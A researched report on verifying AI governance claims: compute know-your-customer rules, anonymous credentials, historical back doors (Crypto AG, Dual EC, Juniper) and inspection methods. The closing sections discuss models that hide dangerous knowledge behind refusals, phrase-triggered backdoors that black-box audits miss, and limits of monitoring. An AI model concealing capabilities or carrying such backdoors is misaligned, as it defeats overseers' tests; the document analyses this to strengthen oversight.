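*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who buy enough computing power to develop a leading model. Egan and Heim hoped this would warn the government of sudden advances and close gaps in export controls. Their later comment to the government, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, added that cloud providers already measure each customer's use to bill for it, and can cut off access at any time. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for rules of this kind for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any such rules took effect.

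A narrower American rule came into force on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, wants to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 processors, and networked data centers can count as one. An operator therefore has to know where each large customer's ultimate owner is based, which in principle it could know without knowing the customer's name.

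AI developers have introduced checks of their own. From April 2025, organisations that wanted OpenAI's advanced models through its API had to have someone submit a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. In June 2026 a ChatGPT user posted a screenshot of a request for ID and a live selfie video. Since July, Anthropic's policy has allowed it to ask for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that this affects only a small subset of users, whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists more reasons for verification, including access to "certain capabilities" and routine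 checks. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic's staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

Both companies insisted on a physical document and refused digital IDs, so a customer whose phone could prove a single fact without revealing the rest still had to show the whole passport.

### Signing a message without reading it

The American cryptographer David Chaum invented the blind signature in the early 1980s. In a 1985 article, *Security without Identification*, he proposed that people could use a different pseudonym with each organisation and carry credentials from one organisation to another without anybody linking the pseudonyms. He compared a blind signature to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a slip inside that the signer never sees.

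The digital version can use RSA, a common signature method. As in the payroll example, only remainders count, here after dividing by 33. The issuer publishes the modulus 33 and the public exponent 3, and keeps the private exponent 7 secret. A customer wants the issuer to sign the message 4 without seeing it.

1. **Blind.** The customer picks a secret number, 2, and calculates 4 × 2³ = 32. She sends 32 to the issuer.
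2. **Issue.** The issuer checks that she qualifies, perhaps by looking at her passport. It then calculates 32⁷, which leaves a remainder of 32, and returns that number.
3. **Unblind.** She divides by her secret number, and 32 ÷ 2 = 16. This is the issuer's signature on 4.
4. **Show.** Later she gives a website the message 4 and the signature 16. The website calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4, so the signature is valid.

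This works because raising 2³ to the seventh power gives 2 again after wrapping around. The issuer has in effect signed the message and multiplied the result by 2. The customer then removes the 2. Signing the message, 4, openly would also have given 16, since 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16.

If the website and the issuer later compare records, the website has 4 and 16 and the issuer has 32, which doesn't identify the customer. Somebody with the message 5 and the secret number 7 would also have sent 32, because 5 × 7³ = 1,715, which leaves a remainder of 32. The issuer's record fits either message equally well, so no amount of computing power could reveal which one the customer had.

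Real systems use a modulus of more than 600 digits. They also hash the message first, because otherwise anyone could multiply two signatures together and get a valid signature on a third message. The message is a long random number. To prevent double use, the website keeps a list of the numbers it has accepted and refuses any already on it.

An issuer that can't read the message it signs can't vouch for what is in it. Its signature means only what the issuer has said the key stands for, such as "this person is over 18", so an issuer that wants to certify twenty different facts needs twenty keys.

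### A credential that lasts

Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a practical system in 2001 that lets a holder use one credential many times. The issuer signs a set of data that includes a secret number known only to the holder. The holder then gives each website a fresh zero-knowledge proof that she has the signature, without showing it, so the proofs don't reveal whether two visits came from the same person. BBS signatures, named after a 2004 paper by Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, are more compact. One short signature covers a list of attributes, and the holder can prove something about one of them while hiding the rest.

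But a holder whose visits look unrelated could open a thousand accounts. To prevent this, her software calculates a pseudonym from her secret number and the name of the service. Suppose her secret is 6, one service's name hashes to 2 and another's to 3, and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Her pseudonym is 18 at the first service (the remainder of 2⁶ = 64) and 16 at the second (the remainder of 3⁶ = 729). The proof shows that she calculated the pseudonym correctly. She gets the same pseudonym every time she returns to the first service, so a ban there lasts, but with full-sized numbers nobody can tell that the two pseudonyms belong to the same person.

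### What is already in use

Privacy Pass, which uses single-use tokens, is probably the most successful system of this kind. The web company Cloudflare introduced it in 2017 so that users of Tor, an anonymity network, could solve one puzzle to prove they were human and then skip the next few. Apple built a version into its devices in 2022, and the internet's main standards body published the protocol in 2024. A dishonest issuer could still link tokens to people by signing each person's with a different key, so users need a way to confirm that the same key is used for everyone.

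Some AI services already use this technique. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses blind signatures to confirm that a request comes from an entitled device without showing which one. Brave, a browser company, gives unlinkable tokens to subscribers of its AI assistant so that it can't connect their payment details with their chats. A developer could sell larger amounts of computing in the same way. A customer would pay $20 by card and receive blind signatures on 200 random numbers, each a token worth 10 cents of computing. The developer would know that she had bought tokens, but not which requests were hers.

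Single-use tokens are a poor way to control access to dangerous capabilities, though. Someone seeking help with a weapon can split the task into ten harmless-looking questions, and a developer that can't link the questions won't notice. A lasting pseudonym works better because the developer can monitor the whole account and ban it without knowing whose it is.

Government credentials are further behind. Every EU country is supposed to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) adds that the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements.

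The wallets may also be less private than the law requires. An ordinary digital signature is a unique number, so anyone who sees it twice knows it belongs to the same person. A presentation from the Hasso Plattner Institute describes the usual workaround: the issuer gives each holder a batch of copies of a credential, each with a different signature, and the holder uses each copy once. This prevents two shops from matching their records, but a shop and the issuer can still do so together. Partisia argues that the EU's law requires unlinkability while its implementing rules prescribe a format that can't provide it.

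Bormann and Lehmann (2026), in *SoK*, describe two solutions. Governments could adopt signatures designed for zero-knowledge proofs, or they could keep today's signatures and have the phone prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid one. Google used the second approach for age checks in its Wallet app and released the code in 2025. The second approach is probably quicker because governments would not have to replace every system that issues an ID.

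Age checks may bring these tools to AI companies first. The Commission asked every member state to deploy a standard age-verification app by the end of 2026, either separately or inside a wallet (Ververis, *O que é preciso saber sobre a App de Verificação de idade*, 2026). The app lets people prove that they are over 18, and should do so without revealing their identities, according to CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026). A proposed EU law would extend age checks to AI services and eventually rely on the wallets, according to Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026).

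### One credential for each person

Many checks on AI users are meant to stop banned users from returning with a new email address. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer would give each person no more than one. The holder would have a different pseudonym at every service, and neither the services nor the issuer could link these pseudonyms, even by pooling their records.

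A developer could then allow one account per person and permanently ban anyone who misuses theirs. But proof that someone is human isn't evidence that they are trustworthy, and they can let an AI agent use the account at any time. For help with dangerous biology, a developer would want another credential, perhaps from a university or biosafety authority, showing that the holder works in an approved laboratory. A single proof could cover both credentials without naming the person or the laboratory.

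### A check for one compute buyer

Suppose a company called Elm wants to rent 1,200 H100 processors for 90 days, and a regulator wants to know about anyone who uses more than 2 million GPU-hours in a quarter. Elm goes to a licensed issuer, which could be a bank or a company registry. The issuer inspects Elm's papers, traces its owners and signs a credential that states where Elm and its parent company have their headquarters and when the credential expires. The credential also covers a number that only Elm knows.

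Elm then proves to a cloud provider that it holds a valid credential and that neither location is on the embargo list. It also supplies a pseudonym, which it calculates from its secret and the label for the current quarter. All providers use the same label, so Elm has the same pseudonym with every provider until the quarter ends. Each provider sends the regulator the pseudonym and the hours used, which it already measures for billing.

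| | Issuer | Cloud provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm's name and owners | Yes | No | No |
| Whether Elm passes the ownership rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where Elm rents chips | No | Only its own dealings with the pseudonym | Yes, by pseudonym |
| Hours used | No | Its own share | The total, by pseudonym |

If the total passes 2 million, the regulator sends a demand through the provider. Elm must identify itself to the regulator within, say, two weeks, or the provider switches off Elm's machines. Customers below the threshold stay anonymous, and nobody needs a secret key that can unmask them. BIS would have to agree that such a proof satisfies its rule, since a provider that guessed wrong could be breaking export law.

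### Split orders and lent credentials

The shared pseudonym lets the regulator catch split orders. If Elm rents 400 processors from each of three providers, each provider reports 864,000 GPU-hours, well under the threshold. The regulator adds up the three reports and gets 2,592,000.

Elm could also split the order among subsidiaries, each with its own credential. To prevent this, the issuer would have to give a whole corporate group one secret number, so that all its companies share a pseudonym. Competing issuers make that harder, because Elm could get one credential from each. The issuers would have to share a list of the groups they had already certified, so they would all learn who was looking to buy computing power. When pseudonyms change each quarter, Elm could also run half its job in the last weeks of one quarter and the rest at the start of the next. A pseudonym that lasted a year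 would mostly fix this, but it would let providers follow Elm for longer.

Lending is harder to stop, and it already defeats passport checks. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026), relaying a Telegram channel, describes middlemen in Russia who charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a Claude account verified. They reportedly recruit Tajik, Kyrgyz and Uzbek citizens on building sites and pay them a small fee to show their own documents. The source is weak, but the trade is plausible.

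An anonymous credential could make the problem of stand-ins worse, because the developer couldn't compare a new user's face with earlier ones. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed tying all of a person's credentials together, so that lending one means lending them all. That would deter someone whose bank account and medical record are protected by the same secret. A phone can also keep the secret in hardware that won't export it, although the owner can still hand over the phone. Limiting each person to one account at least stops a stand-in from selling the same identity repeatedly. Buyers of computing power can do something similar to lending a credential, since a respectable company can rent chips and resell access to them, and no credential can detect that.

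### Payments, prompts and cancelled credentials

Paying can also identify Elm. At an assumed $2 an hour, 864,000 GPU-hours cost about $1.7 million, and a bank transfer of that size would carry Elm's name. Elm could buy blind tokens from a payment company and spend them with the provider, but few customers spend exactly that much, so anyone who saw both the token purchase and the payment to the provider could match them. Fixed amounts and delays hide a $20 subscriber among thousands of others, but they give much less protection to a company with perhaps a few dozen peers. If Elm keeps the same machines running when its pseudonym changes at the end of the quarter, the provider will also know that both pseudonyms belong to the same customer.

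For large buyers, it is therefore more realistic to let the provider know who Elm is and hide the name only from the regulator, which would still get the totals under a pseudonym. This would at least keep the government from building a list of who is computing how much.

People who use AI models reveal their identity mainly through what they type. A user who asks for help with a cover letter supplies a name and a career history, and an AI agent that reads a user's email has access to much more. A developer that keeps these chats can often identify the account holder, whatever credential she used. The credential still helps, because the developer doesn't hold a passport scan for each account, but it needs to be combined with short retention periods or the private inference services described earlier.

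Issuers also need to cancel credentials, for instance after discovering that Elm's papers were forged. The simplest method is to make credentials expire quickly. If Elm has to renew weekly, it can keep computing for up to seven days after the issuer stops trusting it, which on 1,200 processors is 201,600 GPU-hours. Daily renewal cuts that to 28,800. Another method is to keep a public list of cancelled credentials and have each holder give a zero-knowledge proof that its own isn't on the list. Moro (2026) points out that this adds overhead, that a phone has to present a credential within a few seconds, and that the secure hardware in phones doesn't support the unusual cryptography these proofs need. A cloud customer proves its status from a server, so these limits mostly affect people using models.

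Suppose a pseudonymous user gets a model's help with a pathogen and somebody falls ill. The developer can ban the pseudonym, but the police want a name. They can't get one if the system uses Chaum's blind signature, because the issuer's records fit every customer equally well. The 2001 system has an optional feature for this, in which the holder attaches her identity in encrypted form and a designated authority can decrypt it. The authority could then unmask anyone, including innocent users, so the key would have to be split among several parties. Society has to decide whether to allow tracing before the misuse happens, because nobody can add it afterwards. A ban is probably enough for ordinary chatbot use, but tracing seems worth its risks for help with dangerous biology, provided users know about it when they sign up.

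### The case for asking for a name

Ordinary identity checks already work, and police and courts know how to use the results. A named customer can also answer follow-up questions, which matters because the people who define a credential's attributes won't foresee every reason for concern. The largest buyers of computing power have little anonymity anyway, and the public has a strong interest in knowing who they are, so Egan and Heim's original proposal still looks right for these buyers.

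The argument is weaker for people who only want to use a model. There may be hundreds of millions of them, nearly all harmless, and a database of their passports and faces would be a valuable target for thieves. A company that collects full passports also learns things it doesn't need to know. In October 2026 users complained that Anthropic had blocked them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One said he lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) found that Anthropic's list of supported regions doesn't mention nationality. Anthropic hadn't commented, so the reason for the blocks is unclear. If the rule is about where people live, he could have proved his residence with an anonymous credential, without revealing his nationality.

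Checking users without identifying them depends on the service asking only for what it needs. Once a credential makes nationality easy to prove, a service can demand that proof from everyone. The EU's data protection supervisor lists this kind of over-disclosure among the main risks of identity wallets (EDPS, 2025). EU law tries to limit it by making services register in advance which data they will request.

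Anonymous credentials also leave the issuer able to exclude people. A government that denies someone a credential could shut that person out of every service that requires one, and the services wouldn't know, because they would never see an application. Refugees and people whose governments won't renew their passports would be the first to suffer. Allowing banks or charities to issue credentials as well as the state would help, even though some people would then hold more than one. Duplicates do no harm in an age check, but they matter a lot when someone has been banned for seeking help with a weapon, because that person could return with another credential. For such bans, it may be better to have a single issuer and an appeal to a court.

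## What happens when a trusted intermediary is secretly controlled?

A single issuer of credentials would be one more party everybody has to trust, alongside the chipmaker that signs attestations and the company that hosts a neutral test. Any of them might secretly be working for somebody else. Intelligence agencies secretly controlled a Swiss company that governments trusted with their diplomatic messages, and very probably did the same with a published standard for generating random numbers. In both cases people raised the alarm years before the main disclosures, and customers kept using the product.

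### Crypto AG

Crypto AG made machines that governments used to encrypt messages to their diplomats, soldiers and spies. Its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, had supplied 140,000 hand-cranked devices to the US Army during the Second World War, and later moved his business to Switzerland. In NPR's *Uncovering The CIA's Audacious Operation That Gave Them Access To State Secrets*, the Washington Post reporter Greg Miller says Hagelin first agreed to keep his best machines from countries that worried the United States. By the mid-1960s the CIA was paying him to do so. When electronics replaced gears, Hagelin needed technical help, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave him designs that it could break.

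Hagelin then wanted to retire. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company through an entity in Liechtenstein that hid their names. Each held half the shares from 12 June 1970, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. Usually only the chief executive and one or two board members knew who owned it.

More than 120 countries bought the machines, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). They included Iran, Saudi Arabia and NATO members such as Italy and Spain. Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, intelligence historians at the University of Warwick, put the number at over sixty. During the Camp David peace talks of 1978, the NSA read the Egyptian delegation's messages to Cairo, so the American hosts knew what Egypt was willing to concede. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company, because they didn't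 trust a Western supplier and could build their own machines.

The company exported both strong and weak machines. The weak ones also produced scrambled text, but an agency that knew the algorithm could decrypt it with a realistic amount of work.

### Forty years of warnings

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and weakened the machines it sold abroad. According to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, the police then consulted the army's signals office, which recommended in 1979 obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. The office didn't get one until 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the machine's circuits didn't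 match its manual.

Some of the company's staff were suspicious too. Crypto AG hired the mathematician Mengia Caflisch in the late 1970s, against the advice of the CIA and NSA. She took the machines apart and found flaws she couldn't explain. Managers rejected the fixes that she and others proposed, and she eventually left.

In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's best salesmen, Hans Bühler, and questioned him for nine months about the machines, though he knew nothing about the rigging. After his release he told journalists of his suspicions, and the company dismissed him. Crypto Museum reports that the CIA and BND would have preferred to keep him close.

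The Swiss police interviewed Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company in 1994. Only two could describe any alleged tampering. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, but gave up in 1995 without identifying the owners.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had learned in autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto AG, but it told the police that it had no indication of foreign intelligence services behind the company. It was collecting technical details so that it could break the company's weak machines itself. An agency that discovers a back door may prefer to use it, which is a reason not to make intelligence services the only inspectors of shared equipment.

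The BND sold its half of Crypto AG in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018. Schneier on Security's *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* repeated the already public allegations in 2008, twelve years before anybody published proof.

### The disclosure and the inquiry

In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the operation after obtaining an internal CIA history of almost 100 pages, along with German documents. The governments that had bought the machines said little, and Swissinfo points out that any comment would have meant admitting their own negligence.

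The Swiss committee interviewed 32 current and former officials and published its findings that November. It concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for Crypto AG's activities, because its intelligence service had agreed to work with the Americans. Swiss law allowed this, but the service had told no defence minister until 2019. The committee also found that the service had destroyed files from foreign partner agencies between 2011 and 2014, against the rules.

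According to the report, Switzerland's neutral image makes Swiss companies useful as cover for foreign spies. The customers had good reason to think that Switzerland would not spy for either superpower, but they could not tell from its neutrality who owned the company. Companies in a neutral country that hosted AI tests would be useful as cover for the same reason.

The committee was satisfied that Crypto AG never sold the Swiss government a weak machine. It partly credited Swiss experts, who could examine the machines and even influence their design. But another Swiss company did sell the government insecure machines. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) says that SRF identified the company as Omnisec and that the buyers included the Swiss intelligence services. A local supplier is therefore safer only if the buyer can also check the equipment.

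The committee nevertheless advised the government to buy encryption only from domestic companies. Two rival states sharing a device can't both follow that advice, since one side's domestic supplier is foreign to the other.

### A standard with a hidden key

Encryption keys are random numbers, so anyone who can predict a computer's random numbers can read what it encrypts. A random-number generator keeps a secret internal number, called its state. At each step it calculates one number to release and another to become the next state.

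In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved several random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC). Dual EC used two constants, *P* and *Q*, and the standard did not explain where they came from. A toy version, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, shows why their origin matters. Suppose *Q* is 5, *P* is 10 and the current state is 7.

1. The generator releases 5⁷, which leaves a remainder of 17.
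2. It calculates its next state as 10⁷, which leaves a remainder of 14.

An outsider sees only the 17. But suppose whoever chose the constants got 10 by cubing 5, since 5³ = 125 leaves a remainder of 10. That person can also cube 17 to get 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14, the generator's next state. From there they can calculate every later number, starting with 5¹⁴, which leaves 13.

Anyone could find the exponent 3 by trial and error here. Dual EC used points on a curve and far larger numbers, so nobody could feasibly work out the relation from the constants. The relation therefore acts as a secret key, and nobody can tell from the constants whether anyone has it. Someone who has it would need only 32 bytes of output, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, and computers often send that much random data openly when setting up a secure connection.

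Members of a standards committee had raised the problem before publication. Emails NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. A consultant replied that the NSA had rejected a more standard way of generating it, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door at a leading cryptography conference. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting it. NIST kept the generator, Dual EC, in its standard. The standard let users create their own constants, but a product had to use the published ones to get government certification for its use of Dual EC. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen point out in *Dual EC* (2015) that the generator was also much slower than the alternatives and its output was less random, so it had little to recommend it even without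 a back door.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had a programme to weaken commercial encryption and the standards behind it, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The New York Times linked the programme to the 2006 standard, and NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its software toolkits. RSA denied making any deal intended to weaken its products. NIST withdrew Dual EC in April 2014.

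Nobody has published the NSA's key, so the evidence is strong but still circumstantial. Shumow and Ferguson's warning failed partly because they could show only that a back door was possible. Whoever chose the constants could have proved they were safe at the start by generating them in a way that others could check, but nobody required this.

### A back door changes hands

Juniper Networks, an American company, used Dual EC in its NetScreen devices, which protect the connections between an organisation's offices. Juniper replaced NIST's *Q* with its own constant. It also said that a second generator reprocessed Dual EC's output, which should have made any weakness harmless, but the second generator never ran because of a programming error.

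In 2012 somebody altered the code again, according to Cryptography Engineering (2015), the blog of the cryptographer Matthew Green. The intruder replaced Juniper's constant with another, presumably one they held the key to. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) found that the changed constant had made it possible to decrypt customers' traffic passively, from a recording.

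The intruders took control of an existing back door by changing a few numbers. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that they belonged to a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. If so, a generator that the NSA had promoted helped one of its main adversaries. Juniper never explained how it chose its original constant, so somebody may have held the key to that constant too.

Knowledge of Crypto AG's weaknesses also spread beyond the agencies that planted them. Swiss intelligence obtained the algorithms, as did the services of Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France through an alliance with Germany called Maximator. A government that demands secret access to AI monitoring equipment should expect others to find or share that access.

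### China's dispute with Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and said American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

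Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that hackers could exploit any secret control, and that governments should not require such controls.

Reber's general argument fits what happened to Juniper. But outsiders can't check his statement about the chips, because Nvidia keeps its designs secret. Crypto AG's salesmen also assured customers that their machines were secure, and most of the salesmen believed it. China's accusation is no better supported, and its government wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, which gave it a motive to make the accusation.

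The dispute matters for AI agreements because some proposals would openly build location checks or usage limits into chips. Publishing how such a feature works would distinguish it from a back door, but a Chinese buyer would still need to confirm that the chip does nothing else. Accidental flaws, like those behind the enclave attacks of 2025, make this harder, because an inspector who finds a weakness may not be able to tell whether it was deliberate.

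### Ways to vet shared equipment

An open design lets every party look for weaknesses, which Crypto AG's customers could not easily do. Dual EC was a published standard, and experts found its weakness within about a year. But openness helps only if somebody has the power to reject a suspicious design. For a shared monitoring device, each side could have a veto over any part whose purpose or origin the designers can't explain.

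Designers can also use constants that are easy to explain, such as the digits of pi. This limits their freedom to pick a number with a hidden weakness, though less than it seems. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou et al., 2014) analyses how an attacker could choose a weak curve that still meets the public's criteria for a trustworthy one. Suppose a designer derives a constant in four steps, with 20 plausible choices at each. That gives 20⁴, or 160,000, constants the designer could plausibly justify. If a secret weakness affects one in 10,000, the designer can expect about 16 of them to be weak.

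A joint lottery is safer. Each party picks a random number, publishes a commitment to it, and reveals it only after everyone else has committed. The parties then hash all the numbers together to get the constant. Nobody can steer the result as long as one party chose honestly and the rules don't let anyone withdraw after seeing the others' numbers.

Reproducible builds would expose an intruder who tampered with the finished program, but not one who changed the source code, because everyone would then rebuild the same altered version. To catch that, reviewers also need to see every change and ask why it was made. Someone should have questioned the new value for an unexplained constant in Juniper's code, but outsiders couldn't see the source.

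Inspectors can check hardware by taking apart randomly chosen devices. Suppose the developer supplies ten identical monitoring devices and has rigged one. If the inspectors pick one at random to install and dismantle the other nine, they have only a 10% chance of installing the rigged device. The other 90% of the time, they will find the tampering if they can recognise it.

Inspectors may still fail to recognise sabotage. The Swiss signals office had a suspect machine and couldn't decide whether it had been rigged, and sabotage inside a modern chip can be even harder to spot. Random selection also can't reveal a weakness that every copy shares, although comparing machines from different customers might have exposed that Crypto AG sold two grades of security. Inspectors also need quick access. The Swiss authorities waited five years for one machine, so an AI agreement should give each side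 the right to remove and examine any device within days of a warning.

Buying from several suppliers helps if they are independent. A system can combine random numbers from two unrelated generators so that the result is unpredictable as long as at least one generator is sound. Juniper's second generator would have given similar protection if it had run. But one party can secretly control several suppliers. In 2007 Swiss intelligence told the parliamentary committee that many makers of encryption devices built in weaknesses for certain customers, and that the United States and some of its allies were behind this.

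### What nuclear inspectors have tried

Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. They have to take measurements to verify that a country is dismantling real warheads, but the measurements can reveal secret details of the design. One answer is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes the measurement and shows only a green or red light. The host country worries that the instrument secretly records the data, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green every time.

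In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test in *Nature* that keeps the secret out of the instrument altogether. It sends neutrons through the warhead to an array of detectors, which count how many arrive at each point. These counts would normally form a picture of the inside, so beforehand the host secretly loads each detector with the opposite of the expected count. In these invented figures, a real warhead brings every detector to 10,000:

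| Detector | Loaded by host | Added by real warhead | Total | Added by fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 3,900 | 10,900 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 7,200 | 10,000 | 6,400 | 9,200 |
| 3 | 5,500 | 4,500 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 10,000 |

The inspectors see only the totals. If the warhead is real, the totals are all the same and reveal nothing about its design. Neutron counts vary randomly by about 100 at this level, but the fake's errors of 800 and 900 stand out.

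The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a reference warhead they already accept as real, and toss a coin to decide which set of detectors goes with which object. If the host has prepared a special set for the fake, half the time that set ends up with the reference warhead and the totals come out wrong. A host who cheats this way has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten rounds.

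The proposed detectors contain liquid droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics that either side could rig. The inspectors can count the bubbles with their own equipment because the totals contain no secrets. However, the inspectors must never learn what the host loaded, and an honest mistake in positioning the warhead could produce uneven totals that reveal part of its design. The inspectors also need a genuine reference warhead, perhaps one they pick at random from a deployed missile. In 2016 the researchers reported a successful experiment with arrangements of metal cubes, which are much simpler than warheads.

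Glaser and Moritz Kütt later built a measuring instrument around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Nobody in 1975 could have rigged the chip for a warhead inspection decades later, and its circuits are large enough to examine under a microscope.

AI inspectors could use a chip like this to read a power meter or check a seal, but it is far too weak to rerun any part of a large model. The neutron test relies on comparing an object with a known original, which is similar to checking whether a developer is serving the model that auditors tested. Zero-knowledge proofs can already do this check for short exchanges. Monitoring a data center is harder because the work changes constantly and inspectors have no reference copy of everything a developer may legitimately run. The proposal for optical splitters and a sealed evaluation room follows the warhead researchers in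 keeping the shared parts simple enough to inspect. But the computers inside the room would still handle the developer's secrets, so both sides would have to trust the room.

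## Which safety-relevant facts can be verified today, and which cannot?

Even with equipment that both sides trust, an overseer could confirm only some of what it wants to know about a developer. The table below grades eight claims by how far methods for checking them had progressed by December 2026. "Deployed" means somebody uses the method routinely, and "piloted" means organisations with real secrets have tried it. A "prototype" has worked only in a laboratory or in parts. "No known method" means nobody has shown a way to check the claim for a leading model when the developer wants to cheat.

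| Claim | Grade | How to check it | What the check assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| This answer came from that model | Deployed (enclaves), prototype (zero-knowledge proofs) | Attestation, or a proof that matches a commitment | Nobody has tampered with the chip or stolen its keys; for proofs, the checking program has no flaw |
| The model got this score on a secret test | Piloted | Double-blind evaluation in an enclave | Whoever hosts the machine is honest |
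| The tested model is the one customers get | Prototype | Matching fingerprints from the test and the service | The overseer can check or sample every route by which customers get answers |
| Training stayed below a limit | Prototype | Counting chips and rerunning declared work | The overseer knows about all the chips |
| The developer did not train on certain data | No known method | Planted facts and searches of the declared dataset catch some cases | The declared dataset is complete |
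| A safeguard is on whenever staff use the model | Prototype | Attestation of the software on the developer's own servers | Staff have no other copy of the model |
| No undisclosed model or data center exists | No known method | Satellites, chip records and insiders give partial evidence | Nothing that matters is small enough to miss |
| The model is safe | No known method | Tests, and study of the model's inner workings | The tests cover every way it could do harm |

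Some of these grades are generous. The first grade holds for ordinary customers, but not against a developer that attacks its own machine. The grade for safeguards is based on services that attest to the software around a model for customers' benefit. Checking a company's own staff would require moving all their work onto machines that can attest to their software in the same way.

### What the checkable claims have in common

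The claims near the top of the table are about a particular computation. An enclave or a proof can establish what that computation produced, but not that it was the right one to run or that the developer ran nothing else that day.

It is much harder to show that something didn't happen than that it did. An overseer may need only one convincing trace to prove that a developer trained on a forbidden document, such as an invented fact from the document that the model repeats. Ruling out such training would require accounting for every training step. Even then, a search of the dataset might find nothing because another model had paraphrased the document first.

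An overseer can feasibly verify a negative claim when it has a complete list of what to check. If an enclave can run only one program, attesting to that program rules out all others on that machine. An overseer can apply the same reasoning to a building by counting its chips. But cryptography can't supply a complete list of buildings, so the overseer needs another source for it.

A rule is therefore easier to enforce if it calls for evidence that something happened. Baker and colleagues point out that an overseer can skip or simplify parts of the work when it only needs to verify a positive claim about how a developer used its chips. For example, a law could forbid companies to serve untested models, or it could require every answer to come with an attestation that a tested model produced it. Under the second version, any customer who gets an answer without an attestation has found a violation.

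### Why a verified score doesn't show that a model is safe

Suppose an enclave test confirms that a model answered 12% of a set of pathogen questions correctly, below an agreed limit of 20%. The model may know little about pathogens, or it may know a great deal and have learned to refuse, in which case someone who removes the refusals gets a dangerous model. The score is genuine in both cases, but it doesn't show which is true. Baker and colleagues warn that rules of this kind may not capture the policy goal behind them, and suggest conservative thresholds that governments revisit as understanding improves.

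Sampling also limits what an overseer can verify. If a model gives no dangerous answer to 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, an overseer can be 95% confident that it would give one to fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts. A service that answers ten million similar prompts a day could still give up to 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The estimate also doesn't apply to people looking for help with a weapon, because they don't choose their prompts at random.

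Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. With this access, an auditor can show that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that there are no other failures. For example, an ordinary test will probably never reveal a backdoor triggered only by a particular phrase.

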